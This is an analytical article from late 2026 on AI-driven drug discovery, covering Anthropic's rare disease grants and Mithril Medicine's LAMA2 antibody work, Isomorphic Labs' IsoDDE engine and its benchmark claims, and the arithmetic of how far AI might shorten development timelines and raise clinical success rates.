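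Anthropic announced grants for rare disease research in July. Each recipient gets $50,000 in Claude credits over six months and access to Claude Science. Half of the program supports basic research, such as studying the mechanisms of rare diseases or testing how well AI models handle them. The other half supports biotechnologists and young companies developing drugs, who might use Claude to look for a measurable sign in the blood that a treatment is working. Applications closed on 2 August. Recipients can use Claude Opus or other generally available models that Anthropic has approved for biology, according to Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026).

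The Monarch Initiative, an international consortium, is an early partner on the basic research side. Medical databases name and define the same rare disease in different ways, so a researcher who searches one of them may miss patients recorded in another. Monarch's Mondo Disease Ontology reconciles these definitions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can't solve the whole problem, and that the field also needs more data and better ways to diagnose patients.

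The grants are credits for Claude, so a small laboratory can't use them to buy mice or pay a contractor to make an antibody. They also cost Anthropic less than their face value, because Claude is its own product. Still, $50,000 in credits could help a lot if a group has data but too few people to analyze it.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services have all pledged computing credits and expert help to RAPID, a US government program that uses AI to diagnose and treat rare diseases, according to ARPA-H, the health research agency that runs the program.

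### Mithril Medicine

On 27 October Anthropic announced that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a biotechnology company whose only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. Anthropic had made the purchase in July and did not publish the price, according to 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the deal. Mithril's two programs became some of Anthropic's first, and Tranbarger joined Anthropic to run them and start more for rare diseases.

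Mithril works on LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy and on a group of disorders called the α-dystroglycanopathies. Both are rare, inherited and often severe. Children with the LAMA2 disease are usually weak from birth. Many never walk, and as they grow they may need a machine to help them breathe.

The cause lies in how muscle cells attach to their surroundings. Every contraction strains the cell's outer membrane, which would tear without support. *Dancing with the DGC* (Tranbarger, 2025) describes the large cluster of proteins that prevents this, called the dystrophin–glycoprotein complex. It connects the skeleton inside the cell to the mesh of proteins outside and absorbs shock. One of its parts, dystroglycan, extends out of the cell and binds to laminin-211, a protein in the mesh.

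In LAMA2 disease, the child makes too little working laminin-211, so dystroglycan has too little to bind to. In the α-dystroglycanopathies, the laminin is there, but dystroglycan lacks the sugar chains it needs to bind to it. Either way, the muscle cell comes loose from its support, and repeated use damages it.

Mithril's treatment is a bispecific antibody. An ordinary antibody is shaped like a Y and has two identical arms, whereas a bispecific antibody has two arms that attach to different things. One arm of Mithril's antibody holds the muscle cell and the second holds the mesh outside it, forming a bridge where the natural link has failed. In children who make no laminin-211, the second arm must hold some other part of the mesh.

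Because this approach doesn't alter the faulty gene, one bridge might work for all patients with α-dystroglycanopathies. Faults in many different genes can cause these disorders, and a gene therapy would need a separate version for each. A combined group of patients is also easier to recruit for a trial and more attractive to a company that might one day sell the drug. However, some of these disorders also damage the brain and eyes. A bridge between muscle cells and their surroundings would not treat that damage, and antibodies barely enter the brain.

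Other researchers had already proposed a bridging antibody for the α-dystroglycanopathies and reported better muscle function in treated mice, so the idea did not come from Claude. In his February 2025 essay, Tranbarger credits two 2024 studies that mapped the whole protein complex in near-atomic detail. He argues that this knowledge could lead to treatments that act outside the cell for several neglected dystrophies. He was then an entrepreneur in residence at the venture capital firm Atlas Venture, which later helped him found Mithril and funded it.

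Claude mostly ran the company's operations. Eleven outside laboratories did the experiments, which left the company with contracts, shipments, schedules and data in many formats to manage. Claude kept track of the projects, organized contracts and results, drafted emails and helped plan experiments. Tranbarger set the direction and judged the results. He had part-time scientific advisers and had worked in biotechnology finance and at the gene-editing company Prime Medicine. Small biotechnology companies have outsourced their laboratory work for decades, usually with a handful of employees to manage it. Mithril is evidence that an experienced founder can now manage it without most of those employees.

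Mithril went from the idea to encouraging results in mice in less than 18 months. That is quick, but nobody knows how long the founder would have taken with two or three colleagues and no AI.

### What happened to the mice

Mithril has reported animal results only for the LAMA2 disease. According to 字母榜, mice on the highest dose scored about twice as high as untreated mice on grip strength and some other measures of muscle strength. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the highest-dose group.

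The difference in deaths could be due to chance. If the treated group also had eight mice and the antibody did nothing, five deaths falling at random among the sixteen would leave the treated group with one death or none about one time in seven. The strength results are better evidence, because a doubling is a large effect and every surviving mouse contributes a measurement. If the weakest untreated mice died before the strength tests, the comparison would understate the benefit, since only the stronger ones would be left to measure.

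This is a good result for an early experiment. The next step is to repeat it with more mice, preferably in a laboratory where the staff don't know which animals received the drug. Mouse results in muscle disease have been misleading before. A child has far more muscle than a mouse, and the antibody would have to reach all of it for years without provoking the immune system. Tranbarger noted in 2025 that most earlier attempts to restore or stabilize this protein complex had failed, and that even the approved treatments helped patients less than hoped.

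Anthropic expects to be ready for a first human trial at the end of 2028 at the earliest, if the drug continues to do well, according to 龙. That is more than two years after the announcement, and longer than Mithril took to get from the idea to testing in mice. Before then, someone has to choose a final version of the antibody, develop a reliable way to make it, test its safety in animals and apply to a regulator. Claude can draft the documents and plan the studies, but it can't make the cells that produce the antibody grow faster or shorten an animal study that has to run for several months. The trials themselves will take years, so the drug cannot be approved before the 2030s.

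### How neglected are these diseases?

The two dystrophies are neglected in one sense. The LAMA2 disease affects only a few people in every million, no drug treats its cause, and large companies have mostly worked on Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which is far more common. Tranbarger fairly describes several of the rarer dystrophies as underserved.

Others are investing in these diseases and researching them too. Atlas Venture, a venture capital firm that hopes for a return, put money into Mithril before Anthropic did. In February, BioWorld's *Dual AAV gene therapy improves LAMA2 muscular dystrophy in mice* (2026) reported on a gene therapy that uses two harmless viruses as carriers. Private money also goes to other rare genetic diseases. GondolaBio, which runs many such programs at once to spread the risk, started at the end of 2024 with $300 million, according to *Finding the Next Rare Disease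 Drug* from Cincinnati Children's. For researchers without such backing, the US National Institutes of Health's Therapeutics for Rare and Neglected Diseases program provides help in kind to move a molecule from the laboratory towards patients, according to an FDA staff biography.

None of Anthropic's public drug programs concerns a tropical disease. It may have undisclosed programs, since in October it described the dystrophies as only part of its drug discovery work. But the new programs Tranbarger plans are also for rare diseases.

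Anthropic's closest work to tropical medicine is an experiment with scorpion venom. *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), published on 20 October and filed under "Global health", describes how an internal research model designed minibinders against toxins that attack the nerves. The model worked from one prompt and four follow-up messages, which Anthropic wrote with Citrini Research, an investment research firm. Adaptyv and Twist Bioscience, which had tested Claude's designs in August, then measured whether 211 of the new designs attached to the toxins.

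Scorpions sting more than a million people a year, mostly in hot countries, and kill a few thousand, many of them children. Existing antivenoms come from the blood of animals, usually horses, and can cause allergic reactions. A small designed protein might be cheaper to make and easier to store, so the target makes medical sense. But Anthropic presents the work as an experiment in speeding up drug discovery and has announced no plan to turn the designs into an antivenom.

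### Who would take a drug to patients?

Médecins Sans Frontières and several public research institutes founded the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) in 2003. DNDi is a non-profit with few laboratories of its own. It decides what patients and clinics need, raises money from governments and foundations, and finds partners for each stage of drug development.

DNDi's drug for sleeping sickness shows how long this can take. Tsetse flies spread the parasite that causes the disease, which is nearly always fatal without treatment. Patients had to receive the older drugs for its late stage intravenously in a hospital, and many live days away from one. DNDi wanted a treatment in tablet form, and in 2005 it found fexinidazole, which the German company Hoechst had shelved in the 1980s. DNDi tested it with the national sleeping sickness programs in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and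 the Central African Republic, while the drug company Sanofi handled manufacturing and regulatory applications. European regulators gave a favorable opinion in 2018, and the FDA approved the drug in 2021. Sanofi donates the tablets, and the World Health Organization distributes them.

Developing fexinidazole took DNDi 13 years, even though the molecule already existed. A better way to design molecules would have saved very little time, because most of the effort went into trials in places with few roads or laboratories. DNDi has estimated that it can develop an entirely new drug for €60 million to €190 million, including the cost of failures. This is far less than large drug companies usually report, but a non-profit still has to raise the money from donors for each drug.

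龙 reports that Anthropic plans to expand its drug work substantially and to use Claude in human trials as well. That would go beyond its June promise of preclinical work, but using Claude in a trial doesn't mean Anthropic will pay for it. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic has not named anyone to fund trials of the LAMA2 drug, manufacture it or supply it, and has made no commitment on price.

Anthropic could afford an early trial. It could also license the antibody to a drug company, which seems more likely because the company would bring factories, trial staff and experience with regulators. Public incentives for rare diseases would help make the deal attractive. The childhood disease voucher may not be among them, because Congress has renewed that program only until September 2029, less than a year after the earliest date for a first trial. The drug company would also set the price unless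 Anthropic put conditions in the licence, and at typical rare disease prices the drug would reach children in rich countries long before children elsewhere.

Anthropic could not count on licensing out a drug for a tropical disease, because no buyer would expect to recover its costs. Anthropic would need a partner like DNDi, or would have to pay for the trials and supply itself. DNDi and similar organizations already have the trial networks and ties to health ministries that Anthropic lacks, and they could use help finding new molecules.

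## How does Isomorphic Labs design drugs, and how far has it got?

Isomorphic Labs designs drugs with models that it builds itself and keeps secret, whereas Claude mostly runs specialist models that other groups built. In 2025 Max Jaderberg, then Isomorphic's chief AI officer, described the aim as "a very general drug design engine" that the company could use on one disease after another. He said this in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, and Sequoia has since invested in the company.

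### From AlphaFold 2 to IsoDDE

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists used to find that shape by experiment, for example by crystallizing the protein and passing X-rays through it, which could take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape by comparing the protein's amino-acid sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, and enough of these hints determine the shape. Demis Hassabis and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

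AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape without a drug attached, which isn't enough for drug design because many proteins change shape when a drug binds. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, takes the protein's sequence and the chemical structure of another molecule, such as a drug. It starts with the atoms scattered at random and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement. The model predicts the protein's shape and the molecule's position at the same time, which researchers call co-folding. Older docking software usually held the protein rigid and tried to fit the molecule into it.

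AlphaFold 3 learned from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures that scientists have measured. It works well on proteins and molecules that resemble those in the archive but can perform poorly on unfamiliar ones, as Isomorphic Labs (2026) acknowledged when it announced IsoDDE, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, on 10 February 2026. This is a serious weakness for drug design because the most valuable targets are often ones that nobody has managed to drug.

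IsoDDE is a set of models that work together, and the company has described only some of them. One part does the same job as AlphaFold 3 but works better on proteins that change shape. Some proteins change shape when a molecule binds to them, which biochemists call induced fit. Others have cryptic pockets, hollows that open only when a molecule is there to fill them. In one of the company's examples, IsoDDE correctly placed a molecule in a cryptic pocket between the two halves of NKG2D, a receptor on immune cells, while AlphaFold 3 failed to do so.

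IsoDDE also estimates affinity (how tightly a compound binds to a protein), which AlphaFold 3 does not. The compound's position alone doesn't show this, because two compounds that differ by a few atoms can sit in the same position, yet one may bind a hundred times as tightly. IsoDDE can also look for binding sites on a protein before anyone has found a molecule that binds there. It needs only the amino-acid sequence and takes seconds.

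### How chemists use the predictions

Chemists improve a drug molecule in cycles. They think of changes to it, make some of the new compounds, test them and use the results to plan the next batch. A team may have hundreds of ideas, but making one compound can take a chemist weeks, so the team can try only a few in each cycle.

A predicted structure can give chemists ideas for improving a compound. It might show an empty space beside the molecule where an extra group of atoms could fit, or a part of the molecule that points away from the protein, which chemists can alter to make the compound dissolve better. They can also predict how the same compound would bind to similar proteins that the drug should not affect. If the target has a binding site that those proteins lack, a drug that binds there may avoid them.

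The team then uses affinity predictions to choose which compounds to make. If it has 500 ideas and can make 20 compounds, it ranks the 500 and starts near the top. Chemists have done this for years with physics-based simulations, and the standard method is free-energy perturbation (FEP). The software simulates the atoms of the protein, the drug and the surrounding water while gradually turning one compound into another, and calculates how the strength of binding changes. FEP can be accurate, but each comparison takes a lot of computing, and it normally needs an experimental structure to start from. Isomorphic Labs says that IsoDDE needs no such structure and costs a fraction as much to run.

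Chemists also need to know when to distrust a prediction. These models produce several structures for the same input, with confidence scores, and sometimes rank a wrong structure above a right one. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) examines one possible warning sign, disagreement among 25 predictions for the same protein and molecule.

In an October 2026 post, Jaderberg, by then the company's president, described how much of this cycle an AI agent can take over. 凤凰网's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026) is an enthusiastic Chinese-language account of the post. A designer specifies the target, the effect the drug should have on it, and the required selectivity, solubility and ability to pass through cell membranes. The agent proposes molecules, scores them with IsoDDE's models and improves the best ones for two to four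 days. It tries many kinds of chemical skeleton at first and later concentrates on the most promising. Since improving one property often harms another, it looks for molecules in which no property can be improved without worsening another.

The post compares this with high-throughput screening, in which, it says, machines test a fixed collection of 100,000 to a billion compounds. Chemists could in theory make about 10<sup>60</sup> drug-like compounds, more than the number of stars in the observable universe (Fortune, 2026). No computer can examine them all. At a billion molecules a second, an agent would get through fewer than 10<sup>15</sup> in four days. The agent's advantage is that it can propose any molecule in that space instead of choosing from a fixed collection.

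Jaderberg's main example is a protein he calls Target D. Researchers made some of the agent's molecules and compared them with reference molecules from the scientific literature, which had taken human experts three to five years to develop. According to 凤凰网, the agent's molecules performed better in laboratory tests of their effect at different concentrations. This is the most relevant result the company has described, because it comes from testing physical molecules in a laboratory. But it covers only one target, which the company chose, and nobody else can repeat the comparison while the target and the molecules stay secret.

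### The benchmark results

Isomorphic Labs has published far more detail about IsoDDE's performance on computer benchmarks. Its technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), presents the results, and the article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives the main figures.

| Task and benchmark | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
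| Placing a drug-like molecule, least familiar cases (Runs N' Poses) | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Placing a drug-like molecule (FoldBench) | 75.99% correct | AlphaFold 3: 64.90% |
| Placing an antibody on its target (FoldBench) | 75.58% correct | AlphaFold 3: 47.90% |
| Placing an antibody very precisely, 334 new cases | 39% correct | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Affinity (FEP+ 4) | correlation 0.85 | FEP+: 0.78 |
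| Affinity (OpenFE) | correlation 0.73 | FEP+: 0.72 |
| Affinity (CASP16) | correlation 0.75 | next best method: 0.65 |
| Finding binding sites | score 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Finding cryptic binding sites | score 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

The claim that IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy comes from the first row. Runs N' Poses contains 2,600 high-quality structures of proteins with small molecules attached, sorted by how closely each resembles the models' training data. IsoDDE got half of the least familiar group right, and AlphaFold 3 less than a quarter. On FoldBench, which has a more ordinary mix of cases, accuracy rises from about 65% with AlphaFold 3 to 76% with IsoDDE. A chemist working on a well-studied kind of protein would therefore see much less improvement than the claim suggests. The improvement would be greater for an unfamiliar kind, though IsoDDE would still be wrong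 about half the time.

An antibody grips its target with several loops. One of them, CDR-H3, varies so much between antibodies that models often mispredict its shape. IsoDDE predicted the loop's backbone to within 2 ångströms (about the width of an atom) in 70% of the new cases, compared with 58% for AlphaFold 3. The company raised the share of very precise predictions from 39% to 59% by using more computing power to run IsoDDE from 1,000 random starting points for each case.

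The affinity benchmarks measure how closely predictions correlate with laboratory values, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. IsoDDE is ahead of the commercial simulation software FEP+ on one benchmark and about level with it on the other. The FEP+ 4 benchmark covers only four proteins, all kinases, a family that drug companies know very well. CASP16 was a 2024 competition whose entrants had to predict affinities before they could see the answers. Isomorphic Labs presumably ran IsoDDE on the task later, so its score is weaker evidence than the entrants' scores.

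Suppose the true affinities of the team's 500 ideas follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If the team picks the 20 compounds with the best predictions, they will typically bind about 50 times as tightly as the average idea with a correlation of 0.78, and about 70 times as tightly with 0.85. By this rough calculation, the better correlation brings a useful but modest gain. The larger benefit is probably speed, since a team with enough computing power to simulate 500 compounds with FEP could rank many thousands with a fast model, including for targets that have no experimental structure.

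IsoDDE's weakest results are on cryptic binding sites. The score in the last two rows of the table measures how well a model picks out the amino acids that line a binding site without also flagging wrong ones, and 1 is perfect. IsoDDE scores 0.75 on binding sites in general and 0.17 on cryptic ones. That is better than P2Rank, a widely used open program, but a chemist who followed up IsoDDE's suggestions for cryptic sites would get many false alarms. Isomorphic Labs says its search for binding sites approaches the performance of fragment soaking, but that seems generous for cryptic sites. In fragment soaking, researchers soak a protein crystal in small molecules and see where they stick.

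### The cereblon example

Isomorphic Labs uses cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark damaged proteins for destruction, to illustrate the search for hidden sites. Thalidomide and its derivative lenalidomide, a blood cancer drug, attach to cereblon and make it mark other proteins too. For about 15 years, researchers believed that drugs could act on cereblon essentially only in the pocket where thalidomide binds. In 2026, Dippon and colleagues reported an experiment that found a second pocket, away from the first and invisible until a molecule binds there.

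Given only the sequence of cereblon, IsoDDE located both pockets. When the company specified the two molecules, lenalidomide and SB-405483, IsoDDE placed each in the right pocket and orientation. Its predictions were off by 0.12 and 0.33 ångströms on average, much less than the width of an atom.

Finding the old pocket is an easy test, because the Protein Data Bank has contained structures of cereblon with lenalidomide since 2014. Finding the second pocket is much harder, and is a good result. A tool that had flagged it ten years ago might have saved researchers a long search. But the experiment came before the prediction, and the company chose which case to show. The low average score for cryptic sites suggests that IsoDDE would not do as well on most proteins. A prediction that the company published before anyone had looked for the pocket would be more convincing.

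### What can outsiders check?

Independent scientists were impressed by IsoDDE but frustrated by how little the company disclosed about it. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called it "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. He was most struck by its accuracy on unfamiliar molecules, which he took as a sign that the company had done something quite new, but he said outsiders knew nothing of the details. The 27-page technical report explains very little about how the models work or what data they learned from. By contrast, DeepMind had described the AlphaFold models at length in journals and made them available to other researchers.

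This secrecy leaves it unclear where the improvement comes from. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic Labs had tried hard to get access to drug companies' private structures, so nobody outside could tell how much that data had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the open model Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his team was still making gains with public data. Jaderberg said that Isomorphic Labs has several versions of IsoDDE, some of which use other data sources for work with partners. The version in the technical report may therefore differ from the one used to design a given drug.

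The benchmarks are mostly public, so anyone can run another model on the same cases and compare the results with IsoDDE's published scores, but nobody outside the company can run IsoDDE itself. The blogger amorehead objects to this in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, and also notes that the company reported nothing on DNA or RNA, which AlphaFold 3 handles. The blogger thinks the decisive test will be in the wet lab. AlQuraishi, Corso and amorehead all work on open models and have an interest in openness, but their objection is valid. Isomorphic Labs could answer it without revealing its methods, for example by entering the next blind competition, where the organizers withhold the answers until every team has submitted its predictions.

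Five months later, the OpenDDE Project (2026) reported in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* that its open model had reached IsoDDE's level of accuracy on part of the task, predicting how molecules fit together. It has released the model, code and benchmarks. Its own results show that OpenDDE still trails IsoDDE on antibodies. OpenDDE gets 70.0% of the antibody cases in FoldBench right, which closes about four fifths of the gap between AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE if Isomorphic Labs used the same cases. On a newer set of antibodies it scored 66.4%, compared with 51.0% for ESMFold2, the open model that Wilke credits for much of Claude's success with minibinders.

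OpenDDE makes IsoDDE's scores more believable, since a second group came close to them using published methods. It also suggests that a lead in predicting structures may not last long. But OpenDDE does not yet predict affinity, and it has no counterpart to the unpublished parts of IsoDDE.

Anthropic has been more open about its experimental results than Isomorphic Labs. It released the data from its August protein test, including the failures, while Isomorphic Labs has published no hit rate. But Anthropic's minibinders were a demonstration, and Isomorphic Labs has a commercial reason to hide molecules it hopes to sell. Patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so some of those molecules may be disclosed before the company chooses to present them.

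### The programs

Isomorphic Labs has more than 20 programs but has not said publicly how many have a final molecule, so it is hard to tell from the total how close any one is to patients. Across the industry, most programs at this stage never reach a trial.

Besides its own programs in cancer and immune disease, the company works on targets that its partners choose. Johnson & Johnson has joined Novartis and Eli Lilly as a partner. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American drug company MSD, known as Merck in the United States, agreed to combine its data with IsoDDE for cancer research. Partners can examine the molecules and laboratory data in private, so their willingness to sign is better evidence that the technology works than a benchmark is, although a large drug company can afford to back many approaches that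 may fail.

Jaderberg's October post goes beyond the partnerships, describing new biological mechanisms and molecules that open previously unknown pockets, with wet-lab tests to confirm their effects. A drug that used such a pocket could act on a target that others had given up on. The company has again not named the proteins.

### The first trial

Isomorphic Labs has pushed back its target for the first human trial by a year. Hassabis said in 2024 that AI-designed drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of 2025, according to Agent Scout (2026). In July 2025 the company was still preparing for trials. Reuters reported the delay in January 2026, and the new target is the end of 2026.

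Since then the company has expressed confidence but has not become more specific. In its press release on an earlier funding round, Jaderberg said that the engine had identified "viable candidates with unprecedented speed". The announcement of the November round describes the company's preclinical results as "setting the stage for clinical entry", but gives no data or trial date. Part of the new money will pay for the staff and systems needed to run trials. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) likewise describes the company as still trying to move from AI models to medicines in the clinic.

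By early December, Isomorphic Labs had not announced an application to a regulator or a first patient, and no one else had reported either. Both could have happened without public notice, because the FDA keeps applications confidential and US law does not require companies to register Phase 1 trials publicly. But to begin a trial in the United States by 31 December, a company would have had to apply by about 1 December, because the FDA requires a 30-day wait. It could start faster in Australia, where many companies run their first trials because they usually need only an ethics committee's approval.

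A year's delay is common in drug development and may have an ordinary cause, such as a batch that failed its quality checks or an animal study that needed repeating. Five years from founding to a first trial would also be respectable, because the company had to build its models first. But the delay does show that an agent that proposes molecules in four days has not removed the slow steps that follow.

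Other companies are well ahead of Isomorphic Labs in clinical testing. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and published positive results from a small Phase 2 trial in June 2025. Dubach notes that Isomorphic Labs leads on computational benchmarks but trails on clinical progress. He adds that Insilico and another competitor, Recursion, own wet labs, which Isomorphic Labs lacked when he made the comparison.

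Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is the closest to approval, with an FDA decision expected in early 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, the kind of method IsoDDE is supposed to replace.

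## How much of drug development can AI shorten?

Anthropic and Isomorphic Labs both assume that designing molecules faster and better will give patients more drugs, and sooner. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, made the most specific forecast at the June launch of Anthropic's Claude Science. He thinks AI could cut the time from drug candidate to approval from about twelve years to seven or eight, and raise the share of candidates that succeed from about 8% to 16%, MedCity News reported. Narasimhan knows how long drugs take to develop, but he also sits on Anthropic's board.

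### The arithmetic of twelve years

Narasimhan splits the twelve years into three kinds of delay: scientists looking for information, companies organizing experiments and trials, and the biological delay, since a study can't end before the animals or patients have had time to respond. He estimates that the biological delay takes up about 60% of the time and expects AI to leave it largely unchanged. The other two take up roughly 40%, or about 4.8 years.

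If AI removed all 4.8 years of delay, 7.2 years would remain. It would have to remove 83% of the delay to reach eight years, and reaching seven would require the biological part to shrink too. Halving the delay would give 9.6 years. Narasimhan expects the search for information to shrink almost to nothing, but he said only that AI could "probably reduce significantly" the organizational delays. His forecast is therefore close to the best case his assumptions allow.

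Twelve years is a fair starting point, though it may be a little high. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) cites an average of 10.5 years from Phase 1 to approval, which leaves a year and a half of the twelve for animal tests and the application to start trials. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for the clinical stage.

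Narasimhan counts only the time after a candidate exists, so he leaves out most of the work that IsoDDE and Claude's protein design are meant to speed up. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, the company has cut the average time from the start of a project to a candidate to 13 months, which is one and a half to three years less than the industry average of two and a half to four years. But in *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), Abbas Kazimi, who runs Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, notes that discovery typically takes up only the first four years of a process that lasts a decade or more.

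The time Claude saves on paperwork does fall within the twelve years. The largest saving so far, on a regulatory document for Enveda, is about three months, or 2% of that period. Removing 4.8 years would take about 19 savings of that size, each on a step that was holding up everything else.

Bristol Myers Squibb aims to cut its development cycle times by 30% with AI, and Boerner told the June event that it was on course to do better. The company already screens all its small-molecule candidates with AI before they reach a wet lab. A 30% cut to the full twelve years would leave 8.4, but it is unclear how many of the steps the target covers. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that development times across the industry grew in 2025 and matched the longest of the past decade, partly because trials took longer to enroll patients. Those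 figures predate Claude Science, so they are weak evidence of what the newest tools can do.

### Waiting for patients

Recruiting patients can take up much of a Phase 3 trial. The trial of rentosertib, Insilico's lung drug, began in September 2026, and each patient takes the drug or a placebo for one year. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Most of the other two years will presumably go into finding about 320 suitable patients at 47 hospitals and clinics in China. Generate Biomedicines treated its first Phase 3 patient with an asthma antibody in January 2026 and expects to need until the first half of 2028 to fill its two trials.

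Recruitment counts as organization in Narasimhan's scheme, so AI could in principle shorten it, for instance by searching medical records for eligible patients. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, doubts that AI will help much. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), he says he expects AI to help with statistics and writing regulatory documents, but not with opening hundreds of trial sites, negotiating with each and enrolling patients. These are the largest costs, and much of the work depends on hospitals and patients outside the drug company's control.

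A more effective drug could shorten a trial, because fewer patients are needed to detect its benefit. The number needed falls with the square of the benefit, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that a drug's quality and the length of its trial are largely separate, because confidence in a drug does not make 1,000 patients enroll any faster. This is mostly right, but it overlooks how much a larger benefit reduces the number of patients needed. Regulators may still want a larger trial to look for rare side effects.

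### The record in trials

By early December 2026 the FDA had approved no AI-discovered or AI-designed drug. The next candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, though whether it counts as one is disputed. The FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Counts of AI-discovered drugs vary because the term has no official definition and the FDA does not record whether a company used AI in discovery. In *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology in 2026, Haque and Sai-Palm counted 117 drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed Phase 1 and only eight had completed Phase 2. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy in the field, reports these figures in its survey *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).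 Another count exceeds 170. The companies in Haque and Sai-Palm's count had taken a median of 6.5 years from founding to their first Phase 1 trial, so Isomorphic Labs, at five years, is not late by that standard.

The best-known estimate of success rates comes from Jayatunga and colleagues' *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), which found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1, well above the historical average. In Phase 2 the rate was about 40%. Both rates are based on few drugs. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, and in Phase 2, four of ten did. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* repeats these figures.

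Jayatunga's group and many later reviewers treat the 40% Phase 2 success rate as normal for the industry. The data firm PitchBook sees it as an improvement on the current average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The figure comes from only ten drugs, too few to be confident in either reading. If each drug had a 29% chance of success, four or more would succeed about one time in three.

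IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data, has newer figures and a better comparison. Roland reports that 75% of AI-enabled programs at small companies succeeded in Phase 1 over the latest three years, a substantially higher rate than for programs without AI at companies of similar size. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2. IQVIA checked that each program had really used AI, which makes the result more trustworthy but the sample fairly small. Too few programs had gone through Phase 3 to analyze.

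The advantage in Phase 1 is probably real, but its size depends on the comparison. Jayatunga and colleagues used a historical average of 40–65%, whereas the FDA's guide for the public says about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programs work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Part of the advantage may therefore come from choosing easier projects.

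### What it would take to double the success rate

If the success rate doubled from 8% to 16%, companies would need 6.25 candidates for every approved drug instead of 12.5. This would help patients more than the shorter timeline, because the same number of candidates would yield twice as many drugs. Faster development only brings each drug forward by a few years. According to The Decoder, the large drug companies together spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development, and have produced only 800 to 1,000 drugs in 120 years. Kazimi, too, thinks better decisions about which molecules to advance may matter more than speed.

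Narasimhan expects the improvement to come from better safety predictions and molecular properties, and is unsure how much choosing patients better would add. Safety and molecular properties matter most in Phase 1, although some safety problems appear only in larger trials. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* gives industry success rates of 52% in Phase 1, 28.9% in Phase 2 and 8.1% overall. These rates imply that about 54% of drugs that pass Phase 2 go on to pass Phase 3 and win approval. Holding that 54% constant shows how much gains in the earlier phases could raise the overall rate.

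| Scenario | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Overall success | Candidates per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 52% | 28.9% | 8.1% | 12.3 |
| IQVIA's Phase 1 rate for AI programs | 75% | 28.9% | 11.7% | 8.6 |
| No failures at all in Phase 1 | 100% | 28.9% | 15.6% | 6.4 |
| IQVIA's Phase 1 rate and Jayatunga's Phase 2 rate | 75% | 40% | 16.2% | 6.2 |

Even if every drug passed Phase 1, the overall success rate would be slightly under 16%. The last row reaches 16% using rates that AI-related drugs have shown, so the forecast isn't absurd. But it depends on the 40% rate, which is based on four successes.

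### Why a well-made molecule can fail

Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 is usually the first real test of whether acting on its target helps people with the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* uses this difference to explain the pattern in the trial record. AI has become good at producing molecules with suitable drug properties, but these can still fail in Phase 2 if the idea about the disease is wrong.

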